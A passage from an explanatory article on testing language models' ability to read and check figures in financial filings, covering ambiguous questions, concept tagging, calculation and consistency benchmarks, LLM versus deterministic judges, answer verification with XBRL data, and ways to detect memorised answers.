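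Some of the omissions may result from how the question was asked. In MultiFinGround, every column in a row is tagged with the same concept, including columns for segments or parts of shareholders' equity. The instructions gave current and prior years as an example of figures to include. A model asked for "profit" could reasonably select the totals for those two years and leave out the share of profit in each equity column. Under the tags, this would count as several omissions, but an accountant might not consider them omissions.

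The answer key seems accurate. The two experts who reviewed a tenth of the items corrected 1.3% of the numbers in a separate task on identifying financial figures, and 2.1% of the figures in the selection task. These corrections changed the reference models' scores on the checked items by at most 1.4 percentage points. The researchers corrected only the items in the sample, so the other nine-tenths probably contain errors at similar rates, which are far too low to explain omissions in a quarter or more of the groups.

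The high recognition scores also depend on having four options. A simple program that matched words in the table with words in the options scored 70.2%. With 20 options, the reference models still scored 89.4–97.5%. Their scores ranged from 35.6% to 95.1% on another task, where they had to pick the one excerpt out of four that expressed a different concept, without being given concept names. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored lowest on this task, about ten points above chance, although it had recognised 98.3% of concepts when choosing from a list.

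### Choosing from the full taxonomy

*FINTAGGING* sets a much harder task. Wang and colleagues gave models figures from American filings made between February 2023 and February 2025, and asked them to match each figure to the right concept out of 17,688. Search software first reduced the list to 200 candidates. DeepSeek-V3 chose the right concept for 18.9% of figures and GPT-4o for 18.3%. Turner (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, quotes a best result of 17% from the first version of the paper.

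The search software limited these scores because it included the right concept among its 200 candidates only about 33% of the time. It did much worse on figures from tables than on figures from sentences. The models also had trouble choosing among candidates. DeepSeek-V3 reached only 21.4% even when the researchers supplied candidates that included the right concept. Both models date from 2024, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

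Choosing the wrong concept is also a different kind of mistake from getting a number wrong. Some concept names in the US taxonomy differ only in whether the amount is before or after tax and certain adjustments. Sharma and colleagues asked six financial professionals to choose the correct concept from a list of five. The professionals did much worse on the items that the researchers' software had got wrong. If experts struggle to identify a company's choice from a short list, a model that picks a similar concept may still understand the figure well enough to answer questions about it.

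*FINTAGGING* is therefore a good test of software for tagging filings, where the exact concept matters. To test whether a model can report Harrow's revenue, it is better to name the item in the question and score the amount.

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it achieves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use one standard | Removes differences between US GAAP and IFRS | The score applies only to companies using that standard |
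| Ask for the figure "as reported" | Tests reading without requiring adjustments | The answers may not be comparable between companies |
| Map concepts across standards | Allows comparisons | Needs expert work and sometimes adjusted amounts |
| Accept several answers | Avoids penalising reasonable interpretations | Can reward a model that confuses two items |
| Report results by standard | Shows where a model does worse | Needs more questions in each group |

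Using one accounting standard is the simplest remedy, and it suits a tester whose users read only American filings, but it does not make a vague question clear. Fastabend's data all came from the SEC, and his question about revenue still had several possible answers.

Asking for the figure as reported works well for items that a company prints once under a clear label. For Harrow, the question could be "What operating profit did Harrow Tools report in its income statement for the year ended 31 December 2025, in millions of US dollars?" The answer is 150, and finding it doesn't require knowing how IFRS would treat the lease. If Harrow never prints EBITDA, or prints both an ordinary and an adjusted version, a question about EBITDA has to give a formula or name the exact measure.

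The tester has to map concepts when the test compares companies. Within IFRS, the shared taxonomy provides most of the mapping, as in MultiFinGround. Between IFRS and US GAAP, the tester has to adjust the figures as well as match the names. To put Harrow's EBITDA on Lindqvist's basis, the tester has to add back the $100 million lease expense. Converting operating profit also requires the interest rate and the length of the lease. An expert has to make such adjustments for each item, and another expert should check them.

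A mapping also needs a date, because taxonomies change every year. *Herculean* (2026), a test of financial agents, pairs each filing with the version of the US taxonomy that the company used. It stores the 2020 to 2024 versions separately, so a later change to a definition does not alter the meaning of an earlier filing.

Accepting several answers makes most sense in closed-book tests of how a model handles everyday questions. Somebody who asks for Harrow's revenue without further detail should probably accept either $1,284 million or $1,240 million. The tester should write the list of accepted answers before seeing any results and keep it short. If the list for EBITDA included 150, 210, 235 and 310, a model could get a mark for nearly any profit figure in the report. The tester should also record which answer the model gave, because a user who compares two companies needs the same measure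 for both.

Reporting results separately for each accounting standard takes little extra work if the test is already large. With 500 questions in each group and accuracy of about 80%, each score has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, and the margin for the difference between two scores is about 5 points, so a gap of three points could easily be due to chance. Even a large gap would not show that IFRS itself is difficult for models, because companies that use it also differ from American companies in language, size and report layout.

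For most tests of reading, it is best to ask for figures as reported and publish separate scores for each standard. Mapping is worth the effort only if users will compare companies across standards.

### Model error or underspecified question

Suppose a tester gives a model Harrow's report and asks, "What was Harrow's EBITDA in 2025?" The answer key lists $210 million, which is operating profit plus depreciation.

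| Answer, $ million | Likely source | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 210 | Operating profit of 150 plus depreciation of 60 | Correct |
| 235 | Harrow's adjusted EBITDA | The question should have specified the measure |
| 310 | The model also added back rent | Model error, because Harrow uses US GAAP |
| 150 | Operating profit | Model error |
| 0.21 | Thousands in place of millions | Model error |

The judgement depends on whether a competent reader could interpret the question in a way that makes the model's answer correct. A number isn't acceptable just because it appears in the report. For example, a reader who knows what EBITDA means would not give operating profit as the answer to a question about EBITDA, even though the report includes it.

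The tester can check a doubtful case by asking again with the missing detail. If the model answered 235 and now gives 210 when asked for EBITDA "before any company adjustments", the original wording probably caused the difference. If it answers 235 again, it has made an error. Repeating the original question several times can also reveal that it is unclear, as it did for Fastabend. However, consistent answers do not prove that the question is clear, because a model may interpret it the same way every time.

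It is better to find ambiguous questions before the test. Reviewers who check the answer key can also note any other answer they consider defensible. The experts who checked MultiFinGround could mark a figure as ambiguous, which removed it from the scoring. They marked 1.6% of the figures they checked in the selection task as ambiguous. Kim and Huang's results included both ambiguous questions and answers for the wrong period. A tester should count these separately because only the wrong-period answers are clearly the model's fault.

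When a company does not disclose a figure, the correct answer is that the figure is undisclosed. Turner, the chief executive of XBRL International, asked Perplexity's financial search tool how much Amazon spends on research and development, which Amazon does not report. The tool confidently gave either an outside estimate or the larger amount that Amazon reports for technology and infrastructure. The question was clear enough to count these answers as errors. Turner's question about Microsoft's segments was less clear. The tool gave the business segments and left out the geographic ones, which was incomplete, but someone who asks about "segments" may want only the business segments.

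If reviewers remove a question as ambiguous after a test, they have to remove it for every model, including those whose answer happened to match the key.

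## Testing calculation and consistency between statements

A tester can also ask clearly defined questions about numbers that do not appear in a filing, such as a growth rate or a missing total. Software can calculate the answers from tagged facts, but a wrong formula will produce an error in the answer key even when every fact is right.

### Answers that the filing does not print

The simplest of these answers are ratios and growth rates. Harrow's revenue rose from $1,190 million in 2024 to $1,284 million in 2025, so its growth was

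$$\frac{1{,}284-1{,}190}{1{,}190}=7.9\%$$

Both figures are rounded to the nearest million, so the growth before rounding was between 7.8% and 8.0%. An answer key that accepted only 7.899% would be more precise than the filing supports. Rounding matters more when the figures are small. If a company's reported profit rises from $2 million to $3 million, the calculated growth is 50%, but growth before rounding could be anywhere from 0% to 133%.

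The question also has to state the formula. Return on assets, for example, can mean profit divided by year-end assets or by the average of assets at the start and end of the year. Growth rates that start from a loss are best left out. The usual formula gives growth of −150% for a company that goes from a loss of $20 million to a profit of $10 million, although its results improved.

Totals can come from calculation relationships, which are part of a filing's XBRL data. In them, the company declares which items add up to which total, and gives each component a weight of +1 or −1:

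$$\text{total}=\sum_i w_i x_i$$

Harrow's gross profit is the sum of revenue, with a weight of +1, and cost of goods sold, with a weight of −1, which gives 1,284 − 800 = 484. XBRL International explains that validation software flags an inconsistency if the reported facts do not add up in the declared way. According to its *Requirements for Calculations 2.0*, this standard check does not infer values that a company leaves out, so the tester's own software has to calculate them.

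A tester can turn a total in a financial statement into a question by deleting it and leaving the figures that add up to it. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) describes 600 questions made this way from the filings of 28 American companies. One asks for Apple's total operating expenses in fiscal 2025. The page still shows $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling and administration, which add up to $62,151 million. A model can also get this answer by subtracting operating income from gross profit, so a correct reply does not show which calculation the model did.

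Accounting identities apply to companies in general, whatever relationships each company declares. The best known is that assets equal liabilities plus equity. Others connect the statements, so net income on the income statement should match the net income at the top of the cash flow statement, and the closing cash balance there should match the cash on the balance sheet. These identities are suitable for testing whether a model can find inconsistencies, but some have exceptions. For instance, the cash flow statement may include restricted cash that the balance sheet lists on a separate line.

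### When correct figures do not add up

Suppose Harrow has three kinds of current assets, in millions of dollars:

| | Before rounding | Printed |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 120.4 | 120 |
| Receivables | 210.4 | 210 |
| Inventories | 305.4 | 305 |
| **Total** | **636.2** | **636** |

The printed components add up to 635, one less than the printed total, although every figure is correct. XBRL International's *Requirements for Calculations 1.1* describes such gaps as common and normal, but notes that the older XBRL 2.1 standard effectively requires the rounded figures to add up exactly. Software that follows the older standard would therefore flag Harrow's total.

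Calculations 1.1, which XBRL International finalised in February 2023, treats each printed figure as a range. Cash of 120 could be anything from 119.5 to 120.5. Adding the ranges for the three components gives 633.5 to 636.5, and the printed total of 636 could be anything from 635.5 to 636.5. The ranges overlap, so the figures are consistent.

With *n* components, all rounded to the same unit as the total, the gap can be as large as (*n* + 1)/2 units. A total with ten components could be out by 5, though a gap of 0 or 1 is much more likely. This allowance hides some real mistakes. For example, if Harrow had printed 634 by mistake, the ranges would still overlap. A tester who inserts errors into accounts should make them larger than the allowance, or nobody could detect them from the page. XBRL US similarly sets a tolerance of 2 when checking that total assets equal liabilities plus equity.

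### Inserting errors into clean accounts

*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, May 2026) tests whether models can tell consistent accounts from inconsistent ones. Panda arranged figures for 43 S&P 500 companies as simplified statements, averaging 37 lines per company. He then changed one number at a time, usually by a fixed percentage between 0.5% and 20%. The main comparison used 43 clean sets of accounts and 62 altered ones. In the prompt, Panda listed relationships to check and told the models to ignore differences within one unit of rounding.

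| Model or program | Altered accounts flagged | Clean accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 94% | 74% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87% | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed program with 15 checks | 52% | 0% |

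Nine runs flagged at least 95% of the clean accounts. Seven of them flagged every account, so their accuracy was 59%, the share of accounts that contained an error.

Panda read GPT-4.1's explanations for its 41 false alarms and found that 39 pointed to real differences between the numbers shown, so poor arithmetic was not the main cause. For Cisco, the model added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion consisted of assets that the simplified statement left out.

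The prompt probably made this worse because its checklist included simplified sums that hold only when every component is present. Panda wrote another version that warns about missing lines, but left testing it across models to future work. His fixed program had the same problem. When he expanded it from 15 checks to 30, it caught every error but also flagged every clean set of accounts.

The clean accounts were also more consistent than real ones. Where the data lacked an item, Panda derived it from others, for example by subtracting equity from total assets to get total liabilities, so the derived figures satisfy the accounting identity exactly. This helps to explain why the 15-check program raised no false alarms, and real accounts with rounding gaps might cause some. With only 43 clean accounts, a model that flags none of them could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 8%.

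Unrounded figures made some errors easy to spot. A 0.5% increase turned $532 million into $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes cited the decimals as evidence. After Panda rounded the altered figures to remove this clue, Claude Sonnet 4's detection rate dropped to 79%. Qwen 3 235B's rate fell from 94% to 84%, and Llama 4 Maverick's stayed at 66%.

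Anyone repeating this kind of experiment should round every inserted error and either show all the components of each total or tell the model that some are missing. Panda also had to exclude three altered accounts from the comparison because the changed number did not appear in the statements given to the models.

### Using recorded filing errors as the key

The Data Quality Committee's automated rules record many of the real mistakes companies make. For the numerical part of *FINAUDITING*, Wang and colleagues turned error messages from three of these rules into 332 cases. In each case, a model receives part of a filing's XBRL data and has to give both the value the company reported and the value it should have reported.

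| Rule | What it checks | "Correct" value in the key |
|---|---|---|
| Negative values | Whether an item that should not be negative has a minus sign | The reported value without the minus sign |
| Declared sums | Whether a total matches its calculation relationship | The sum of the declared components |
| Breakdowns | Whether a total matches its parts, such as segments | The sum of the parts |

The best of 13 models got only 13.86% right. For most models, 70–83% of the failures counted as calculation errors, and Wang and colleagues concluded that models often found the right figures but could not do the calculation. But they limited each reply to 512 tokens, which leaves little room for working. The best-scoring model did not use the required format in 71% of cases, so its low score is weak evidence of how well it calculates.

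That result is also out of date. *AUDITFLOW* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 new violations of the same three rules and gave 100 of the harder ones to coding agents. Without specialised tools, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 solved 83 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra solved 85. The cases and scoring differ from those in *FINAUDITING*, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

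In *AUDITFLOW*, a fixed program with no language model scored 86.70% on the full set of 1,000 cases. The best system combined Claude Sonnet 4.6 with checks similar to the program's and scored 87.70%. In a smaller trial with 300 cases, removing the checks from that system lowered its score from 88.67% to 62.00%, so most of the accuracy came from the checks. Every filing contained a recorded violation, so the test could not detect false alarms, the most common failure in *FINVERBENCH*.

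A more basic difficulty is that the value an error message gives as correct may be wrong. Harrow's operating expenses of $334 million consist of $265 million for selling and administration, $44 million for research and $25 million for closing a factory. Suppose the printed total is right, but the person who prepared the XBRL data left the factory closure out of the calculation relationship. The declared components then add up to $309 million. The rule in XBRL US's *FS Calculation Check with Non Dimensional Data* (2022) would report an error, and an answer key built from its message would list $309 million as the value Harrow should have reported. A model that correctly answered $334 million would be marked wrong. XBRL US lists a component missing from the relationship as one of the usual causes of such errors.

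Breakdowns can produce similar errors. The rule in XBRL US's *Financial Statement Tables Dimensional Cross Check* (2021) tests for inconsistent calculations in the primary statements. If a company lists a subtotal at the same level as its parts, the rule adds both and counts the same amounts twice. A participant in a later competition found that his software had to reproduce this double-counted sum to match the answer key.

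### What the "calculation errors" counted

The competition was the FinReason Cup 2026, which used new cases of the same kind for one of its tasks. Xie, Chen and colleagues, in *FinReason Cup*, the organisers' proposal, planned to report a separate rate for each kind of error. The scoring checks each answer in a fixed order and stops at the first failure:

1. If the answer does not have the required format, it is a structural error.
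2. If the reported value is wrong, it is an extraction error.
3. If the reported value is right but the calculated value is wrong, it is a calculation error.
4. Otherwise the answer is correct.

In *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic*, the participant Beskorovainyi (2026) examined what the third label counted. In all 110 practice cases based on the negative-values rule, the calculated value was the reported value with its sign reversed. This was true of 1 of 120 breakdown cases and 6 of 102 declared-sum cases. In a negative-values case, an entrant who has the right reported value only needs to remove the minus sign to get the calculated value.

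The final test had 680 cases, of which 162 came from the negative-values rule. The organisers did not publish the answers, but published each entry's accuracy by rule and its rate of each kind of error. From these, Beskorovainyi worked out the minimum number of calculation errors on negative-values cases. One of the two joint winners made 14 errors on these cases but only 3 structural or extraction errors in the whole test, so at least 11 of the 14 must have been labelled as calculation errors.

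| Entry | Score | Errors on negative-values cases | Structural and extraction errors, all cases | Calculation errors, all cases | Calculation errors on negative-values cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint first | 97.79% | 14 | 3 | 12 | At least 11 |
| Joint first | 97.79% | 14 | 2 | 13 | At least 12 |
| Third | 97.50% | 16 | 4 | 13 | At least 12 |
| Beskorovainyi (joint 15th) | 95.29% | 18 | 8 | 24 | At least 10 |

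At least 11 of 12 and 12 of 13 of the winners' calculation errors were therefore in cases that required only reversing a sign. This is true only if the pattern in the practice cases also holds in the final test, which seems a safe assumption. The instructions that Wang and colleagues used to build the *FINAUDITING* key define the correct value under this rule as the reported value without its minus sign.

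These errors probably occurred either because an entrant's system added up components when it should have reversed the sign, or because it chose the wrong figure and the judge accepted it. A filing can report several negative values for the same item and period, such as one for each segment, and the questions did not always specify which one to use. Beskorovainyi counted 31 such cases among the 680 in an earlier round. The auditing instructions in *Herculean* avoid the problem by naming the segment or other breakdown when needed to identify a single fact.

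Beskorovainyi's own entry was a fixed program with no language model. It processed all 680 cases in 1.4 seconds and scored 95.29%, only 17 cases behind the winners. He wrote it largely by reproducing the three rules, which are public. The task can therefore measure how well a system reproduces those rules, but a high score is weak evidence that a model can audit accounts.

Following the published rules did not always give the answer in the answer key. For one group of disputed cases, Beskorovainyi ran the official rule software on the filings and changed his program to match the result. His score fell by one case, so he reversed the change.

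### Two judges, two different diagnoses

The organisers used a language model, GPT-5-mini, as the official judge, but they also supplied a deterministic judge that compares the numbers in code. They published results from both judges for one simple baseline program on the same 680 cases:

| Label | Deterministic judge | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 216 | 225 |
| Structural error | 0 | 1 |
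| Extraction error | 74 | 27 |
| Calculation error | 390 | 427 |

The two scores differ by only 1.3 percentage points (31.8% against 33.1%), but the breakdown of failures by cause differs much more. The deterministic judge classified 16% of failures as extraction errors, while the LLM judge classified 6% that way.

The organisers attribute the difference between the two judges' results to the LLM judge recognising equal values that are written differently. Beskorovainyi points out that the figures would look much the same if it had accepted some wrong values. An answer with a wrong reported value should fail the extraction check, but if the judge accepts that value and the calculated value is also wrong, the answer is counted as a calculation error. The published totals do not show which explanation is right. The LLM judge is not always more lenient, since in an earlier round it marked 655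 of the answers from Beskorovainyi's program as correct, while the deterministic judge marked 657.

When a program generates the key, a score measures agreement with that program, and a label such as "calculation error" may count something other than calculation errors. The designer should read a sample of answers under each label before drawing conclusions from the rates. Beskorovainyi also suggests scoring the calculated value separately, only where the reported value matches the key, while still publishing accuracy for each rule. With both figures, a reader could see whether a system has trouble with signs, sums or choosing the right fact.

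### Checking a model's answers against the filing

Calculation relationships can also help to check answers in everyday use, when there is no answer key. VeriFin, which Hall and colleagues published in August 2026, does this in four steps:

1. A language model answers the question using passages from the filing.
2. Another step identifies the items, period and unit that the calculation needs, and the software takes their values from the XBRL tags.
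3. The software takes the formula from the question, the filing's calculation relationships, a list of standard definitions or the text of the filing.
4. It calculates the result and accepts the model's answer if the difference is no more than half a unit in the last printed place. Otherwise it rejects the answer. If it cannot establish the facts or the formula, it makes no decision.

Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on answers from six models to their own 600 questions, 67 from *FinanceBench* and 403 from TAT-DQA, a set of questions on financial documents. It did not accept a single answer known to be wrong. These are some of the results:

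| Answers from | Questions | Correct, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Correct, rejected | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Own 600 | 304 | 0 | 63 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | Own 600 | 560 | 0 | 37 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | *FinanceBench* 67 | 34 | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | TAT-DQA 403 | 282 | 0 | 28 | 80 |

VeriFin was most useful with the weaker model, Qwen3-30B. Of that model's answers to the 600 questions, an LLM judge accepted 166 correct ones and 87 wrong ones, while VeriFin accepted nearly twice as many correct answers and no wrong ones.

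GPT-5.5 answered 597 of the 600 questions correctly. VeriFin rejected all 3 wrong answers but also 37 correct ones, so more than nine in ten of its rejections were false alarms. Investigating every rejection may be worthwhile before a number goes into a published report, but probably not for casual questions.

The 600 questions also favour VeriFin, because Hall and colleagues built them from the same kind of calculation relationships that the software uses to check answers. The other two sets are a more independent test, although 19 of the 59 financial measures in VeriFin's list of definitions are specific to *FinanceBench*. On that set, VeriFin made no decision on 20 of GPT-5.5's 67 answers. All 34 answers it accepted were correct, but with so few answers, the true error rate among accepted answers could still be as high as 10%.

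Some of the mistaken rejections came from using the wrong period or sign. In one case, VeriFin checked a correct answer for fiscal 2025 against figures for 2026. Rounding differences could cause others. If a model correctly copied Harrow's printed current assets of $636 million, VeriFin would add the printed components, get $635 million and reject the answer, because the difference is more than half a million. Comparing ranges, as Calculations 1.1 does, would avoid this but would also accept some answers that are wrong by a million or two.

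## Detecting and limiting memorised answers

A reading test can partly measure memory, because a figure that a model learned in training earns the same mark as one it read in the report. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data included the test questions or the figures that answer them.

### Exposure to questions and exposure to figures

Once test questions are online, a model may encounter them in training. *FinQA* dates from 2021, so a newer model may have seen its questions and answers, and could give the right number without doing the calculation. It may also repeat the test's mistakes. If a model gives one of the 95 wrong answers that Tang and colleagues corrected in older test sets, it has probably seen the original version, although it could have misread the question in the same way as the annotator.

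Keeping the questions private prevents this kind of exposure. Spörer kept his reports, questions and reference answers off the public web until he released Financial Touchstone in late 2025. The protection ended with publication, so he looked for signs of contamination when he added newer models in 2026.

A model may have memorised the answers even if the question set is private, because the figures themselves are public. Harrow's revenue for 2025, for example, appears in its 10-K for that year, in the next two 10-Ks as a comparative figure, in the company's earnings announcement, in news articles and in databases such as Compustat.

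It is hard to establish from outside whether a model saw the test material in training. *EDINET-Bench* (Sugiura, Ishida and colleagues, 2025), which presents a test built on Japanese annual reports, discusses two common methods. One is to prompt the model to reproduce test items word for word, but a model that can do so has not necessarily learned which answer belongs to which report. The other is to measure how predictable the text is to the model, which is impossible with closed models because their developers do not release the necessary probabilities. A simpler method for figures is to ask the model for them without supplying a document.

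### How much models recall

Shah and colleagues ran the largest closed-book study, with 197,011 questions about the revenue of US-listed companies. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the actual figure. Llama-3-70B was right for 54% of companies in 2017 but only 6% in 1995, although filings from both years are online. Recall was better for larger companies and for those whose filings people looked up more often or found easier to read.

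Llama-3-70B also gave more wrong figures for larger companies, with a tenfold increase in market value multiplying the odds of a wrong figure by about 1.2. The odds of right and wrong figures can both rise because the model declined to answer less often for larger companies. Accuracy dipped for 2021 and 2022 in all the models. Shah and colleagues don't explain the dip, but it may be because less had been written about those years when the developers collected their training data.

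A 10% margin also counts some answers that are not memories of the right figure. Harrow's 2024 revenue, $1,190 million, is 7.3% below its 2025 revenue, so a model that remembered the 2024 figure when asked for 2025 would be marked right.

Newer models can recall much more, at least about famous companies. *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents* (Ye, October 2026) tested whether models could recall 126 annual revenue figures to within 5%. Ye gave the models no documents and told them to answer "UNKNOWN" instead of estimating. Ye asked Qwen3.8-27B for each figure in two wordings, and 49% of its replies (124 of 252) were correct. DeepSeek V4 Flash got each question in five wordings, and 84% of its 630 replies were correct.

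The sample is very selective. The 126 figures cover fiscal years 2018 to 2024 at 19 companies, including AMD, Amazon, Microsoft and Nike. That is under 0.3% of the companies that file a 10-K. Ye chose them for a different purpose, comparing pairs of companies with clear differences in revenue growth, and needed complete revenue histories. The 84% therefore shows how much a current model can recall about prominent companies, but it is weak evidence about the average filer.

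Even among these 19, Ye found that Qwen's success at matching a company's name, stock symbol and industry had a correlation of only about 0.1 with its recall of revenue. A tester therefore cannot safely assume that a model that can identify a company can also recall its accounts, or the reverse.

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested GPT-4o's recall of economic statistics and share prices from before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data end, which was October 2023. Its average error on the US unemployment rate was 0.03 percentage points for months before the cutoff and 0.26 points for the 17 months after it. For monthly changes in US employment, the average error rose from zero in the ten years before the cutoff to 97% afterwards. This is good evidence that the earlier answers came from memory, since a model that was only good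 at estimating would not have become so much worse at that date.

Telling a model to ignore memorised information does not work. Lopez-Lira and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5% in each quarter. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for those after. For quarters beyond its actual training cutoff, it was right only 40% of the time, though there were only about five of them.

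Lopez-Lira and colleagues are mainly concerned with forecasting, where a model that already knows the outcome can appear to have predicted it. Extracting a reported number is usually safer because the correct answer is in the report, regardless of later events. They add that even extraction can be contaminated if the model has memorised the relevant facts. How much this matters for an open-book test depends on how often memorisation changes the model's answer.

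### How far memory could raise a score

Suppose a model reads the figure correctly in a share *r* of cases, and memory supplies the right answer in a share *m* of the rest. Its score *S* is

$$S=r+(1-r)m$$

If the model reads correctly 80% of the time and recalls the right answer from memory in 84% of the cases it misreads, it scores 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.84 = 96.8%, with nearly 17 points coming from memory. This is an upper estimate for most tests, because each assumption behind it favours a larger contribution from memory.

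One assumption is that the questions are as familiar as those in Ye's sample. Annual revenue is probably the most widely repeated figure in a company's accounts. A model is much less likely to have memorised the amortisation of intangible assets at a medium-sized medical company, the kind of item Kim and Huang asked about.

The calculation also assumes that a remembered figure is accurate enough to be marked correct. Any answer between $1,220 million and $1,348 million is within 5% of Harrow's revenue, but an exact-match test would accept only $1,284 million. Ye's results do not separate exact answers from close ones, so the share that would pass that test could be far below 84%.

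A model's reading errors and memory failures are probably not independent. The model probably makes more reading errors on unusual items deep in the notes, which it is also least likely to remember. If so, it would answer correctly from memory on a smaller share of the items it misreads than its average recall suggests.

Finally, a memorised figure can help only if the model uses it. A model that reads $1,190 million from the wrong column will usually report that number, even if it could have recalled the right one, because nothing obvious shows that the number is wrong. Memory is more likely to help when the model finds no figure, for instance because the search system retrieved the wrong page.

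| Assumption | Failures rescued | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Recall as in DeepSeek V4 Flash's test | 84% | 96.8% |
| Recall as in Qwen3.8-27B's test | 49% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek's recall, but only half the figures match exactly | 42% | 88.4% |
| As in the previous row, and the model uses its memory in only half the cases | 21% | 84.2% |
| Recall as in Llama-3-70B's test for 1995 | 6% | 81.2% |

The two halves in the table are guesses, chosen to show how quickly the effect shrinks. The table could also understate the effect, because Ye switched off step-by-step reasoning, and a model that used it might recall more than 84%.

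Memory can also lower a score, for example when a model gives a restated figure it learned in training instead of the original figure on the page. The formula does not account for such cases.

It is better to ask questions that a model cannot answer from memory than to correct a published score for memory by running the formula backwards. With *m* at 84%, a one-point change in the measured score moves the estimate of reading accuracy by about six points.

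### Newer filings and smaller companies

The most reliable way to guard against memorised answers is to use figures that a company published after the model's training cutoff. Panda tested error detection on the real accounts of large companies, and acknowledges that he would need such filings, or invented companies, to distinguish memory from reasoning.

A new filing also contains old figures. Harrow's 10-K for 2026 would show revenue for 2026, 2025 and 2024, and only the 2026 figure would be new. Nearly all the filings in Nandula's test date from 2026, but one of its eight groups of questions asks for earlier figures in the main statements. A tester who wants to exclude memorised answers should ask only about the latest period, or report results for earlier figures separately. Memorisation is less of a problem for growth rates, because one of the two numbers in the calculation is new.

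The filing date can also be misleading, since companies usually announce their results first. AMD announced its 2018 results on 29 January 2019, and its 10-K became available on 8 February. A model with a cutoff between those dates could have been trained on the revenue figure. The tester should compare the cutoff with the announcement date and leave a margin of a few months in case the developer's stated cutoff is imprecise.

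Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that adding a small sample of new filings to a test based mainly on old ones is not a reliable check for memorised answers. Researchers may be tempted to do this because new filings are scarce just after a model's release. Suppose a model scores 80% on both 1,000 old questions and 100 new ones. The margin of error for the difference is about eight points, so memory could have added several points to the old score undetected. Detecting a five-point difference reliably would take about 1,000 questions in each group. A tester with that many new questions should use them for the main result.

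Next year's models may have memorised filings that were published too late for this year's models to train on, so the two years' scores on the same questions are not comparable unless the tester replaces the filings each time.

Testing on small companies reduces the recall of memorised answers without the need to wait for new reports. Spörer included lesser-known companies partly for this reason. However, small companies' filings also differ from those of large companies in length, units and tag quality. A lower score on small companies could therefore mean that the model has memorised less about them, that it reads their reports less well or that the answer key is less accurate. Including both large and small companies is still worthwhile, but the difference in scores does not measure memorisation.

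### Altered figures

A tester can make an old filing partly new by changing its numbers. If the tester adds $100 million to both Harrow's revenue and its cost of goods sold, gross profit and everything below it stay the same, and the income statement still adds up.

| $ million | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,284 | 1,384 |
| Cost of goods sold | 800 | 900 |
| Gross profit | 484 | 484 |

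If a figure of $1,284 million is changed to $1,384 million on the page given to the model, an answer of $1,384 million shows that the model read the page, while the original figure almost certainly came from memory. Unlike most other defences, this one identifies memorised answers as well as preventing them from earning a mark. The change has to be larger than the marking tolerance, because with a tolerance of 10%, $1,284 million would still be marked correct.

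The difficult part is carrying the change through the rest of the document. The total in Harrow's segment table also has to rise by $100 million. Revenue growth becomes 16.3% instead of 7.9%, the gross margin falls from 37.7% to 35.0%, and any sentence that mentions "$1.28 billion" needs editing. If the tester misses one of these, the original figure may still be in the document, and an answer of $1,284 million is no longer evidence of memorisation.

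Multiplying every amount of money by the same factor is easier to automate and keeps the totals consistent, apart from small rounding differences. But it leaves growth rates and margins unchanged, so a model could still answer questions about those from memory.

Researchers have used altered data mostly to study forecasts. *The Memorization Problem* cites a study in which GPT-4o's predictions were no better than chance after researchers altered the financial statements. The study's author suspected memorisation. *Caution Ahead*, a Chicago Booth paper on numerical reasoning and look-ahead bias, similarly attributes much of AI models' apparent superiority in accounting and finance to artefacts of the models. *Profit Mirage* (2025) tests trading agents by changing prices, indicators or news while preserving properties such as volatility.

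Altering a company's accounts might reduce forecasting accuracy even for a model with no memory of the company, because the changes can destroy real patterns that help to predict its profits. Reading tests largely avoid this problem, because the right answer depends only on the altered page.

The model may still treat the altered figure as a mistake. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2027), in *Cleaning or Recalling?*, studied a related problem by assigning some well-known films to the wrong directors in tables and asking models to correct the tables' errors. Under the standard instructions, four commercial models changed 68–100% of these names to the real directors. When instructed to rely on the table, they changed 0–40%. These rates should be lower in a reading test, because the model is asked to read a number rather than correct errors. The instructions should still require the answer to come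 from the document supplied.

### Hidden company names

Removing a company's name from a document stops a model from recalling memorised figures only if the rest of the text does not identify the company. Experiments with this method have produced very different results.

| Study | What the model saw | Companies | Identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopez-Lira and colleagues | Opening remarks from earnings calls, with names, numbers, places and dates hidden | Apple, Meta and Microsoft | 100% |
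| Ye | Three passages from filings, with names hidden but numbers and dates kept | 19 US companies | 66% (Qwen), 79% (DeepSeek) |
| Sugiura and colleagues | Tables without names or exact years | Japanese listed companies | 0–5% |

In Ye's test, each model could identify at least one of the two companies in 44 of 48 comparison tasks. When given a list of possible companies, the models identified 92% and 93%. In an example from Lopez-Lira and colleagues, GPT-4o named the furniture company Ethan Allen, as well as the quarter and year, from a transcript that mentioned little more than production bottlenecks, a large foreign order and a network of retail design centres.

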